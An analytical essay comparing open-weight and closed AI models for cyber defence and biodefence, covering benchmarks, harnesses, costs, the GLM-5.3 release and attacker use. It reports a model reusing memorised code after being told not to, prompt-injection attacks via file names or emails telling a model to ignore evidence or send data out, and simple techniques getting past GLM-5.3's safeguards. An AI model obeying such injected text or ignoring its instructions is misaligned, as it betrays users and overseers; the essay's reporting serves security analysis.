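GPT-5.6 Sol solved 9% of the hacking puzzles before the testers' account passed OpenAI's first level of identity verification and 87% afterwards. Between the same two runs, its score on the log investigation fell from 91% to 79% for no obvious reason, so Kassianik and colleagues do not attribute either change to verification.

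Another risk of giving logs to a model is that attackers write part of what it reads. An intruder can put instructions in a file name or an email for the model to ignore the evidence or send data somewhere. CAISI tried 31 publicly known attacks of this kind on GLM-5.2 as it worked with emails, calendars and documents, and none succeeded. When CAISI developed attacks specifically for each model, GLM-5.2 resisted them better than other open models did, but not as well as the American closed models.

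### Aisle's attempt to reproduce the Mythos findings

Days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the security company Aisle argued that cheap models could already do much of what Anthropic had advertised. For *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, its chief scientist, Stanislav Fort, isolated the relevant code for flaws described in Anthropic's announcement and gave it to eight small or inexpensive models, most of them open-weight.

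All eight models recognised a serious flaw in FreeBSD, an operating system, including one that cost $0.11 per million tokens. The 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw was harder because it depends on how numbers overflow when they get very large. OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120b explained it fully and proposed essentially the right fix. Qwen3 32B, which had assessed the FreeBSD flaw correctly, labelled the OpenBSD code safe. Fort concluded that ability in this field is "jagged", meaning that no one model is best at every task, and that a company's advantage comes from the system it builds around the model.

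*Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* objects that Fort gave the models the right piece of code and hints about what to look for. A commenter on *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* compared the task to finding a needle in two pieces of straw instead of a haystack. Fort had acknowledged this in his article, where he described the tests as narrow and argued that good supporting software would isolate the code in the same way.

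After a reader asked about the models' performance on the fixed FreeBSD code, Fort ran six models three times each on both versions. The models reported a flaw in the vulnerable code in all 18 runs, but also reported one in the fixed code in 12 of 18. Only GPT-OSS-120b was correct on both versions in every run.

Those false alarms would be crippling in a full scan. Suppose one function in a thousand contains a serious flaw, and a model catches every flaw but also flags two thirds of sound functions. The share of its alarms that are real is

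$$\frac{0.001}{0.001+0.999\times\frac{2}{3}}\approx 0.0015,$$

or about one in 667. Ordinary code looks less suspicious than code that somebody has just repaired, so the true rate should be better than this. But even if the model flagged only one sound function in a hundred, about ten of every eleven alarms would be false. The supporting software has to remove most of those alarms before a person sees them, and Fort's experiment did not test whether it can.

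Aisle's record with real software is more impressive. By April, Aisle had found more than 180 confirmed vulnerabilities in over 30 projects, including all 12 that OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, fixed in a single release. Aisle later claimed that it could use widely available models to match Mythos at finding unknown flaws, even on machines cut off from the internet. It does not claim to match Mythos at writing exploits. Aisle used a range of models, including Anthropic's, so its record is stronger evidence for its own software than for open-weight models.

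### The software around the model

Engineers call that supporting software a harness. It selects what the model reads, runs its commands, checks its answers and determines its next step. The developer of IronCurtain, one such framework, writes in APNIC's *Finding zero days with any model* (2026) that a purpose-built harness let him find previously unknown flaws with two closed Claude models and the open GLM 5.1. Unlike Fort's experiment, this involved real discovery, but it doesn't show that the three models were equally good at it.

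The clearest measurement of what a harness adds comes from Semgrep, a company that sells tools for scanning code. Semgrep's *We have Mythos at Home* (2026) tested how well models find a common mistake in web applications, in which a user can open somebody else's record by changing a number in the address. The code contains no dangerous command to search for, only a missing check. Semgrep scored each model by combining precision $P$, the share of its alarms that were real, and recall $R$, the share of real flaws it found:

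$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

GLM-5.2 scored 39% with a simple harness. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, scored 37% with Opus 4.6 and 28% with newer Opus models, while GPT-5.5 scored 20% in a general coding harness. But GPT-5.5 scored 61% in Semgrep's own harness, which lists the places in an application where the mistake could occur and sends the model to each one. Opus 4.8 scored 53% in the same harness.

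Semgrep's harness therefore improved GPT-5.5's score by about 40 points, twice GLM-5.2's lead over that model in the simpler setups. Semgrep did not report a score for GLM-5.2 in that harness, which would be the most useful result for a buyer. It warned that its results came from one task, one dataset and one run. The other open models scored between 17% and 23%, so a buyer who chose an open model at random would probably have got poor results.

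Other companies' tests have had broadly similar results. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that Graphistry, which makes investigation software, also found GLM-5.2 on par with leading American models. According to eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI*, GLM-5.2 solved 28 of 59 investigation problems, level with some closed setups but behind Claude Opus, which solved 35 in Graphistry's own harness. In Hacktron's *Open weight models vs frontier models*, DeepSeek V4 found 8 of 15 known flaws in one codebase, GLM-5.2 found 7 and Opus 4.8 found 6. Hacktron suspects that Opus's safeguards lowered its score.

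Even a very small model may be good enough for some reviews. SRLabs' *Beyond Fable* describes an open Qwen model that ran entirely on a Mac laptop and produced about as many findings as Opus 4.6 on a financial app and a voting app, though that doesn't mean its findings were as accurate. SRLabs got its best results by combining the local model with closed cloud models, without sending them any source code.

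Most of these testers sell harnesses, so they benefit when the model seems interchangeable. Their results still show fairly consistently that open models from the summer of 2026 could do routine code review about as well as publicly available closed models, given comparable supporting software. The results do not support the same conclusion about long attacks or the most difficult flaws.

### What a year of scanning costs

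In two AISI comparisons, open models cost much less than closed ones on tasks that both models solved every time. GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task, compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6. DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task, about 1/45 of the $12.50 for Opus 4.5.

These figures leave out every task that the cheaper model sometimes failed. AISI also calculated them from the developers' own advertised prices, although it ran the open models elsewhere. A customer who wants DeepSeek's price has to send the work to DeepSeek. Kassianik and colleagues instead used average prices from three hosting companies and found that the open model cost more for log investigations. DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $8.96 per 1,000 points scored, compared with $2.98 for Opus 4.8. The open model needed 3,363 tool calls, more than five times as many as Opus, and the extra calls outweighed its lower price per token.

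Checking alarms costs money too. If a company makes $n$ scans a year, each scan uses $T$ hundred million tokens at a price of $p$, each produces $a$ new false alarms and each alarm costs $h$ to check, the yearly cost is

$$n\,(pT+ah).$$

AISI paid about $85 per 100 million tokens for Opus 4.6, and estimated $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. Suppose that scanning a large codebase takes 500 million tokens, and that an engineer who costs $100 an hour needs half an hour to dismiss a false alarm. Suppose also that all three models find the same real flaws, but that over the year Opus raises 120 false alarms, GLM-5.2 240 and DeepSeek V4-Pro 360. The amounts of work and the numbers of alarms are invented.

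| Yearly cost | Opus 4.6 | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking false alarms | $6,000 | $12,000 | $18,000 |
| Tokens for monthly scans | $5,100 | $2,760 | $71 |
| **Total with monthly scans** | **$11,100** | **$14,760** | **$18,071** |
| Tokens for daily scans | $155,125 | $83,950 | $2,172 |
| **Total with daily scans** | **$161,125** | **$95,950** | **$20,172** |

The closed model is cheapest for monthly scans, because engineers' time costs more than tokens, but the open models save a lot of money when scans run daily. This assumes that the software records which alarms somebody has already dismissed, so that more frequent scans don't produce more alarms. If it doesn't, GLM-5.2 saves money only if it raises fewer than four extra false alarms per scan, and DeepSeek V4-Pro only if it raises fewer than about eight.

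A tool that reports raw results can raise many more alarms. noze's *GLM-5.3* cites a research project called CyberGym, in which AI-driven testing caused 759 crashes in patched versions of 60 programs. Only 35 of the crashes still affected the latest versions, and people who examined the results identified nine distinct, previously unknown vulnerabilities, about one for every 84 crashes. If engineers had checked all 759 crashes at $50 each, each confirmed vulnerability would have cost more than $4,000 to find. If software had first discarded the crashes that no longer occurred in the latest versions, the cost would have been about $200.

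The calculation also assumes that the models are equally good at finding flaws. If GLM-5.2 misses one flaw that the closed model would have caught, and that flaw costs the company more than $65,000, the saving from daily scans is gone. A company might sensibly run an open model every night and a stronger closed one every few months.

The price difference could be decisive for the volunteer who maintains fifty programs. If each program takes 100 million tokens, $85 a month pays for one program with Opus 4.6, one with GLM-5.2, or all fifty with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The code is already public, so sending it to DeepSeek reveals nothing. But the volunteer still has to check the model's findings and fix any real flaws, and many maintainers were already behind with reports.

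Cost is nevertheless a weaker argument for open weights than it first appears, because closed suppliers sell small models as well. In the log investigation, GPT-5.6 Luna scored higher than either DeepSeek model and cost less per point. Suppliers can also cut prices or give away credits, as OpenAI and Anthropic have both done. Among the most capable models, a cost gap remained in the summer. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that GLM-5.3 averaged $0.68 per task on a general test of office and technical work, while Claude Opus 5 averaged $2.34, with slightly different scores. Competition from open models probably helps to keep closed prices down, which also benefits defenders who use only closed models.

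### Training a model on an organisation's own records

A company that has a model's weights can train the model further, which is called fine-tuning. A security team might train it on old alerts paired with the decisions analysts made about them. For each alert, the training program compares the model's decision with the analyst's and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After thousands of examples, the model may learn that a large transfer at two in the morning is the company's normal backup, but that the same transfer from the payroll system warrants a phone call.

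The team doesn't have to change all the weights. A common method, low-rank adaptation, leaves each large table of weights $W$ as it is and trains two much smaller tables, $A$ and $B$:

$$W'=W+BA.$$

If $W$ has 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, it contains 25 million numbers. With an inner size of 16, $A$ and $B$ together contain 160,000, or 0.64% as many. Training only $A$ and $B$ is therefore much cheaper, and the team can keep one small addition for reading logs and another for reviewing code.

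Fine-tuning can also introduce faults into a model. If analysts missed an intruder last year and marked the traffic as harmless, the model learns to treat similar traffic as harmless. It may also memorise passwords from the logs and repeat them later, so the team has to guard the new weights as carefully as the data. And when the company changes its systems, the old logs are no longer a good guide to normal behaviour.

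Some evidence suggests that specialised training works. AISLE's *How Specialized AI Systems Beat Frontier Models at Cybersecurity* describes CyberPal 2.0, a family of small security models from IBM Research with 4 to 20 billion parameters. The models matched or beat frontier models on several security benchmarks. The largest came first and the smallest second at matching vulnerabilities and bug reports to the underlying type of weakness. The smallest could run inside almost any company.

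This is a narrow classification task that suits small models, and it measures the effect of general security training, not training on one company's records. To find out whether training on its own logs would help, a security team has to run the experiment itself. It could hold back the most recent three months of alerts for testing, train a model on the older ones, and compare it with a model without that training that is given a good written description of the company's systems.

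A team can customise a closed model without changing its weights. It can put its rules and past cases into the prompt, or build a harness that retrieves them when they are relevant. The largest improvement in any of these tests, from 20% to 61%, came from a harness around a closed model. Fine-tuning is more likely to be worthwhile when a team makes the same kind of decision millions of times, because a small fine-tuned model can then replace a large one with long instructions.

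Some closed developers also sell fine-tuning. The training works in much the same way, so on tasks the developer permits, there is no obvious reason for the improvement to be smaller than with an open model, and the customer may start from a better model. But the customer has to send its logs or code to the supplier as training examples, and can't take the trained model elsewhere. The supplier also decides which models customers may train and when to retire them. AISI lists a base model that no provider can change or withdraw as one of the real benefits of open weights. A team that has spent months on training has more to lose from a withdrawal than one that only writes prompts.

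Suppliers of closed models also have little reason to let ordinary customers train away a model's refusals. OpenAI did this itself for GPT-5.6-Cyber, which it offers only to approved members of Daybreak Red. Both penetration-testing firms and criminals can make the same change to an open model themselves, without applying to anyone.

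## The release of GLM-5.3: what attackers and defenders gained

Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 at the end of August 2026, giving penetration testers and criminals alike a much stronger open model. The company had announced the model on 14 August and given selected security partners a head start of about two weeks. The release is the nearest thing to a natural experiment in this dispute, because a few defenders had the model under restrictions before everybody had it without any. It is a messy experiment because other strong models came out in the same months, and nobody can observe what would have happened if Z.ai had kept the weights private.

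### Two weeks for selected partners

Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find flaws by having it practise security tasks in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. The company thought the model was capable enough to justify delaying the release of its weights while it tested and strengthened the safeguards. *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) lists outside testers including the security firms Qi An Xin and Venustech, Tencent's Xuanwu Lab, and researchers from Tsinghua and Nankai universities. Anthropic and OpenAI don't offer their models in China, so these skilled defenders had no legitimate way to use Mythos or GPT-5.6-Cyber.

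*The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) reports that Z.ai launched OpenVuln at the same time, a service that uses GLM-5.3 to scan code repositories for vulnerabilities. Baptista and Chen of Reuters describe a wider initiative, "Open Source Shield", under which Z.ai would audit selected open-source projects and provide model access for defensive work. They quote an observer who called it a kind of Project Glasswing "with Chinese characteristics".

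The two programmes differ most in how much time they gave defenders. Glasswing's first members had Mythos Preview for almost five months before anyone could download a model of similar capability. Z.ai's partners had two weeks, well short of the usual 90 days for fixing a flaw. A large company can repair its own product in two weeks if it hurries, but a volunteer with a backlog probably can't.

eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that Z.ai reserved the most sensitive exploit features for vetted partners. That restriction could only work on Z.ai's own service, and the company acknowledged that it would lose control of the published model.

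The model is also easier to run than its predecessor. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* gives the model's size as 320 billion parameters, less than half that of GLM-5.2. Compressed to four bits per parameter, the weights would need about 160 gigabytes of memory, compared with 372 for GLM-5.2. This lowers the cost of self-hosting for both medium-sized firms and criminal gangs.

### Close to Mythos Preview, and four months behind

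Several organisations have tested GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code. For each flaw, the model submits an exploit, and a grading program runs it and awards up to 16 points based on what the exploit achieves.

Anthropic counted only complete exploits. GLM-5.3 produced one in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56 of 410, according to Vonk (2026), in *Open weights, no brakes*. That difference is too small to mean much. If the attempts were independent, the standard error of the difference between the two success rates would be

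$$\sqrt{\frac{0.122\times0.878}{410}+\frac{0.137\times0.863}{410}}\approx0.023,$$

or 2.3 percentage points, and the models are only 1.5 points apart. On a second test, which asked for control over programs from real open-source projects, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4% of tasks and Mythos Preview in 6%. GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 had both scored zero. Fasano and colleagues, who ran these tests for Anthropic, also found that simple techniques usually got past GLM-5.3's safeguards but failed against Claude's.

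CAISI published a less dramatic assessment on 17 September. It called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cybersecurity so far, but clearly weaker than the best American models and about four months behind them. The ExploitBench results look contradictory until one sees what each tester counted:

| Tester | What it counted | GLM-5.3 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Complete exploits, as a share of all attempts | 12% | Mythos Preview, 14% |
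| Japan's AI Safety Institute | Average points, one attempt per flaw | 52% | Claude Opus 4.8, 33% |
| Z.ai | Average points | 54% | Mythos 5, 78% |
| CAISI | Average points, best of three attempts | 61% | Best American model, 100% |

Anthropic compared GLM-5.3 with a model it had announced in April, whereas CAISI compared it with the best American models available by September. GLM-5.3 came out at the end of August, so if it roughly equals April's best model, it is between four and five months behind, which is close to CAISI's estimate. Barry's estimate is somewhat higher, at six to seven months.

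Both sides have used whichever comparison suits them. But the comparison with Mythos Preview matters more for judging the release, because Anthropic had withheld that model from the public as too dangerous. Even if defenders have newer tools, an old exploit works just as well against somebody who hasn't updated.

The Japanese test shows how easily an evaluation can go wrong. In the first run, GLM-5.3 scored 0.61 points out of 16, far below GLM-5.2, because it submitted nothing to the grading program for 32 of the 41 flaws. After the testers changed three settings in the harness, including whether the model could see its earlier reasoning, its score rose to 8.34. GLM-5.3 reached the highest level, control over what the program executes, on eight flaws, compared with one for Opus 4.8 and none for GLM-5.2. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) (roughly, "China's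 open AI GLM-5.3 has more than twice its predecessor's exploit ability") also reports the institute's cautions that the test ran V8 alone, without the protections of a complete browser, and that the flaws were old enough that the model may have read about them in training.

Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, tested GLM-5.3 on longer attacks. The model completed three of 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once and refused none, the best result Irregular has recorded for an open model. GLM-5.2 had completed none of the challenges in Irregular's earlier suite. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical assessment, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

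Z.ai reported the most encouraging figure for defenders. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find known vulnerabilities, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% and Mythos 5 scored 83.8%. A model that matches the best closed ones at finding flaws but trails them at exploiting flaws would be a good one to publish. Irregular's results cast doubt on whether GLM-5.3 fits that description. Irregular had planted flaws in open-source code, and Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that code the model remembered from training contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs examined. Remembering the original code makes a planted flaw easier to spot, but it won't help a bank check private code the model has never seen.

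GLM-5.3 also repeatedly reproduced memorised code after Irregular had told it not to. Closed models have relied on memorised code in such tests too, but a defender should check how well GLM-5.3 follows restrictions before running it on live systems.

### Exploits made from published fixes

The clearest evidence of what attackers gained concerns the patch gap, the time between a security fix becoming public and reaching users. Firefox's developers work in the open, so outsiders can see a fix before most users have it. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) tested whether GLM-5.3 could take advantage of this gap.

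It compromised all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, using only information available when each version came out. An attacker could read files on a user's computer if the user just loaded a web page. Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing and took less than two days. Epoch AI, where the three work, had first spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox research as a whole. Similar attacks on Chrome failed after Epoch spent about another $100,000.

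Suppose that a fix reaches users $g$ days after it becomes public and that an attacker needs $e$ days to write an exploit. The attacker then has

$$\max(0,\;g-e)$$

days in which to use it. If $g$ is seven, a specialist who needs three weeks is too late, but a model that needs two days leaves the attacker five. A model that needs only one day adds just one more. Most of the damage is therefore done when exploit writing first becomes faster than the updates, and afterwards defenders can gain more by shortening $g$ than attackers can by getting a better model. Firefox and Chrome now update every week. Ament and colleagues think this may still be too slow, and suggest that developers keep fixes private until they are ready to ship.

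This also complicates the case for Glasswing and Daybreak. Each published fix points to a flaw, so a programme that produces thousands of fixes also helps attackers find those flaws. The fixes are still worth making, but users who update late may be worse off than before.

Averaged over six versions, Epoch's research cost at least $17,000 per version, well above the $1,000 figure. An organised ransomware gang could easily pay that, but an amateur probably couldn't unless someone else shared a working set-up. The attacker would also have to get victims to visit the page, and most profitable crimes require more than reading someone's files.

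Publishing the weights may not have been what made these attacks possible. Epoch paid for access to hosted copies of GLM-5.3, and no provider's safeguards, including Z.ai's, stopped the work. If Z.ai had kept the weights private and supervised its customers just as loosely, the same attacks could have worked. But Z.ai could then have tightened its supervision after reading the study, which it can't do for copies on other people's machines. Ament and colleagues don't say whether open models help attackers more than defenders overall.

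### Who repaired flaws with GLM-5.3

Z.ai claimed a large defensive benefit on the day it announced the model. Its disclosure site listed 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects, including the Linux kernel and widely used VMware and Apache software. Axios reported that more than 1,000 were of critical or high severity, while *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* described a similar number as medium-to-high risk. By 18 August, Z.ai had disclosed details of 53 of the vulnerabilities, according to noze, and the other 98% were under embargo.

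Z.ai and its partners made these findings while the model was still restricted, so they are evidence for vetted access, not for publishing the weights. They also come from a company that supporters of open weights often cite. The findings do show that Chinese defenders benefit from a strong Chinese model, since American companies won't sell them access to theirs.

OpenVuln doesn't require Z.ai to publish the weights either. A maintainer submits public code to Z.ai and gets back a list of possible flaws. The service may be more useful than the weights to a volunteer who can't maintain a server.

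Other documented uses came from people with good access to closed models:

| Who used GLM-5.3 | What came of it | Closed models available to them | Whether they needed public weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai's Chinese partners | A share of the 2,436 reported flaws | No legitimate access to American ones | No, they had early access |
| Vercel, an American web-hosting company | A successful trial as a bug scanner | Commercial ones | No, the trial came before publication |
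| Epoch AI | A previously unknown Firefox flaw, now fixed | Commercial ones | No, it used hosted copies |
| Anthropic | Several unknown flaws in a popular browser, reported to its maintainer | Its own, including Mythos | Probably not for this result |

Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, expected the model to be "a boon for defensive security work" because it was cheap. His expectation is reasonable, but it isn't evidence of how many flaws defenders repaired with the model.

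The Firefox repair is a better example. Epoch told Mozilla about the previously unknown flaw that Epoch's recent attacks had relied on, and Mozilla fixed it in the version released on 27 October, which should make similar attacks harder. Mozilla had already searched Firefox with Mythos Preview, yet the flaw remained, which suggests that outsiders with another model can help even a defender who has had the best closed one. But Epoch had spent more than $100,000 on its Firefox work, and a closed model might have found the same flaw for that money.

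None of these cases involves the defender who matters most to the proponents' argument, one who had no adequate closed model and fixed something because the weights became public. Such defenders may well exist. A bank that used GLM-5.3 to fix its private code would have little reason to announce it, and a small company that turned to a hosted copy of GLM-5.3 after Claude refused its request would hardly make the news. But underreporting could also explain missing evidence of attacks, so proponents can't invoke it only for defenders.

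Publication let defenders study the same model that attackers may be using, which is hard to do with a closed supplier. Japan's AI Safety Institute proposes that when an open model becomes able to exploit a certain flaw, a company should check whether it uses the affected product, whether outsiders can reach that product and whether the patch is in place, and then decide how urgently to act. Existing lists show how severe a flaw is or whether attackers have already used it, but not what a particular model can do with it. According to 日本時事新聞, the institute has not yet tested whether this procedure leads to better decisions.

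### A quiet September and "Black October"

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned on 17 August that the Hugging Face intrusion was a preview of what typical attackers would soon be able to do. By early October, there was little visible sign of such attacks. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argued that GLM-5.3 had crossed the threshold that made Mythos Preview frightening, yet there was little public evidence of change more than a month after its publication. He also wrote that the world would have been "more or less fine" if the weights of Mythos Preview had leaked in April. In his view, a leak would have accelerated an existing rise in attacks.

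Lambert was right to demand that warnings be checked against events, but he checked very early. If the release eventually causes $r$ major, publicly known attacks a year at random times, the chance of seeing none in the first $t$ years is $e^{-rt}$. Five weeks is about a tenth of a year. With two such attacks a year, the chance of a quiet start is

$$e^{-2\times0.1}\approx0.82.$$

Even with one a month, it would be about 30%. Victims also take time to notice and report an intrusion, so an early lack of reports is even less informative. The lack of reports in September is therefore some evidence against an immediate catastrophe, but almost none against a serious long-term increase in crime.

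The comparison with April is also flawed because defenders had more time to prepare for GLM-5.3. By the end of August, Glasswing's members had spent months repairing widely used software, and other defenders had been using strong public models. An attacker with the weights of Mythos Preview in April could have targeted that software before it was repaired. If GLM-5.3 did little harm, that may be partly because withholding Mythos Preview gave defenders this time.

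A wave of critical vulnerability disclosures followed, including PHP2Shell and flaws in GitLab, where many companies keep their code. People began calling the month "Black October". On 30 October, in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026), Lambert wrote that he largely stood by his argument but was nervous about it, and that "fine" might be the wrong word. He now expected the industry to be forced into an expensive change in how it handles software. He also gave more credit to those who had warned of instability without predicting disaster. He still thought that people would muddle through, and that open models provide some balance between attackers and defenders.

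Black October is weak evidence against Lambert, because a disclosure, unlike an attack, usually means that somebody found a flaw and told the people who could fix it. Glasswing, Daybreak and OpenVuln are meant to bring this about, and Lambert himself sees the strain on emergency responders as a sign that the system is working. The timing doesn't point clearly to GLM-5.3 either. Someone who disclosed a flaw on 24 October after the usual 90 days would have reported it to the maintainer on 26 July, before Z.ai announced the model. Many flaws become public in less than 90 days, so GLM-5.3 could have found some of the October ones. But once a flaw is public, a cheap model that can write exploits makes it more dangerous, whoever found it.

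Lambert also mentions the theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance at the end of the month. The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026) reports that the FBI held North Korea responsible. Futurism reported in November that Binance's own investigation found months of preparation, sham job interviews and a hijacked AI tool. The security executive Ori Segal pointed out in The Jerusalem Post that the tool belonged to Binance and that the other steps needed no AI. The theft is a poor example of what open weights make possible, because the group behind it is patient, has state backing and steals billions by deceiving people.

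### Which models attackers use

On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents. According to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026), the attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to models. The centre said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not novel, and good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen.

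The rise began just after Z.ai published GLM-5.3, which suggests that the release may have contributed. Other possible causes are Kimi K3, which had been available since July, and improvements over the same months in closed models and in the tools that control the models. The attackers using resold access can serve as a rough control group. If their attacks rose as fast as attacks with open models, the cause was probably something both groups had in common, such as better tools. If attacks with open models rose much faster, the new weights would be a more likely cause. The centre is better placed than most to make this comparison.

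Its description of the attacks also counts against giving GLM-5.3 most of the blame. GLM-5.3 stands out from older open models for its ability to write difficult exploits, but an attacker doesn't need that ability to get into a network with reused passwords and missing updates. A weaker open model can do that work if it is cheap enough to run all day. Defenders of such a network would gain more from installing updates than from any new model, open or closed.

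Attackers were using AI well before August. Saxe cites Anthropic's reports of criminals who used Claude to break into networks and of a largely automated espionage campaign. Axios noted interest in GLM-5.2 on hackers' forums in June. In August, the same week as Z.ai's announcement, researchers at the security company Dream reported that someone had used open-source AI agents to attack Taiwan's government, though such agents can run on closed models. The Japanese institute mentions a reported case in which attackers ran an open-weight model on hijacked cloud machines, so the victim paid for the computing. These cases show that attackers use whatever they can get, but how much of their work depends on open weights is very uncertain.

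Many attackers have access to closed models, although the critics assumed that they lack it or have it only while a provider monitors them. These attackers buy accounts from resellers, steal them, or trick a model into helping. An open model that is only as good as a public closed one therefore adds less to what they can do than the critics suggest.

The claim about being watched is stronger, because even someone who buys resold access to Claude still sends every request to Anthropic. The reseller also probably doesn't offer Mythos, so the buyer usually gets a model with its filters on. GLM-5.3 gave that buyer roughly the exploit-writing ability of Mythos Preview, and no supplier could cut off access. Attackers gained largely what Hugging Face valued in GLM-5.2, which was a capable model that would do the work and ran on machines nobody else controlled.

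How much attackers gained from GLM-5.3 depends on how many of them had no good substitute. Anthropic and OpenAI could help measure this by publishing how many accounts they closed for hacking before and after the end of August. If misuse of their models fell while AI-assisted attacks rose, many attackers probably switched tools. If misuse held steady, more of the rise would have come from people who had not used closed models before.

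## Biology: whether those who prepare for pandemics need open models

An attacker who writes a Firefox exploit with GLM-5.3 can use it only until people install the fix, usually within days. No one can patch the human immune system this way, which is why Amodei singled out biology in his July reply to the open-weights letter. People who prepare for pandemics also use different tools from security teams. Many of their models are small, specialised and already open, while the strongest general-purpose closed models refuse much of their work.

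### Why attack may be faster than defence

Amodei worries that a capable enough model could let someone quickly make a pandemic weapon from easily obtained materials. He wrote for Anthropic that defending against such a weapon would be "a multi-year operational task in the best case". His example is Operation Warp Speed, the American government's programme to develop and deliver COVID-19 vaccines.

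Mozilla writes a software fix once, copies it at almost no cost and lets browsers install it, whereas a vaccine maker has to test its product on volunteers, manufacture every dose and get the doses to clinics. A disease also spreads from one victim to the next without further effort by the attacker, which only some malicious software does. The deaths it causes are permanent, while a company can restore its files from a backup.

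AI may speed up defence too, but faster vaccine design would have saved little time during the COVID-19 pandemic. According to EA Crux Project's *Bioweapons*, scientists showed then that they can design a vaccine within days of learning a virus's genetic sequence. In 2020 about 330 days passed between the publication of the sequence and the first authorisations of fully tested vaccines in Europe and America. If design took three of those days, a model that did it instantly would have saved less than 1% of the time.

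AI could save more time by picking candidates that are less likely to fail in trials. There was little sign of this by April 2026, when Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) reported that no fully AI-designed drug had passed phase 3, the large trials that usually precede approval. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), an international body that funds vaccine development, wants new vaccines ready within 100 days, which would be a huge improvement but still about fourteen times as long as the week between Firefox updates.

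Earlier detection could help more than faster design. If cases double every $T$ days, responding $x$ days sooner means facing fewer cases by a factor of

$$2^{x/T}.$$

When cases double every week, a ten-day head start reduces their number by a factor of about 2.7. Programs that monitor for outbreaks or check orders for custom-made DNA can also improve as quickly as any other software. The comparison with computer security works well for these defences.

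Others reply that a biological attack takes laboratory skill, which a chatbot can't supply. Reuters' *Anthropic Quietly Sets Up Biology Lab As It Ramps AI Drug Program* (2026) gives this some indirect support, since even the developer of one of the strongest models set up a physical laboratory to go beyond computer tests. But defenders need laboratories too, and the need for skill does little to stop trained scientists. In September, CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reported that the company had blocked scientists whose use of its models could support weapons development. In *Anthropic report* (2026), Gounder, a physician, puts the number of cases at five and stresses that Anthropic acted voluntarily. If the scientists had run an open model themselves, its publisher would not have seen those conversations.

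Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) concludes from the company's own tests that Claude Fable 5 could give a malicious user capabilities they could not find elsewhere. Fable 5 came out in June 2026. If open models trail in biology by the four to seven months that AISI measured for hacking, an open model with similar abilities would arrive between October 2026 and January 2027, but the lag in biology may be quite different.

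*When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* estimates that openly releasing models able to help amateurs significantly would kill around 100,000 people a year, averaged across all possible outcomes. It also argues that even this toll would not settle the matter, because openness could reduce larger dangers from AI by speeding up safety research. The estimate is one person's judgement. Experience is a poor guide to whether it is right, because a 1% yearly chance of an attack that kills ten million people would give the same average, and ten years would then pass without an attack about 90% of the time.

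### Who the defenders are and what they use

OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* names several defenders and what they intend to do with GPT-Rosalind, the company's closed model for the life sciences:

| Defender | Work | Use of GPT-Rosalind |
|---|---|---|
| CEPI | Faster vaccines against epidemics, including Ebola | Has access for this work |
| Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory | Designing and evaluating treatments and vaccines | Examining how AI can help choose candidates, alongside simulation and laboratory tests |
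| Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory | Screening altered enzymes for possible treatments | Plans to add it to a protein-engineering platform |
| Fourth Eon Biosecurity | Checking DNA orders for dangerous sequences, including new designs | Testing it in its screening systems |

OpenAI also offers the model to selected government partners for early warning, diagnostics and outbreak planning, work that public health laboratories do. The list leaves out defenders who chose another developer's model, and most of its entries describe plans rather than results.

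Academic biologists also depend heavily on specialised biological models, which learn from protein or DNA sequences instead of ordinary text and do jobs such as predicting a protein's shape. Righetti, Lukosiute and Black write in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* that researchers used to distinguish two risks, that general language models would make existing knowledge easier for novices to use and that specialised models would help experts do things nobody could do before.

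That separation is breaking down because language models can now operate the specialised models. The biodefence newsletter *Five Things* (2026) describes a RAND study in which AI agents picked the right biological tool about 80% of the time, but their accuracy after that was mixed. The study did not fully test whether the agents could complete a whole job.

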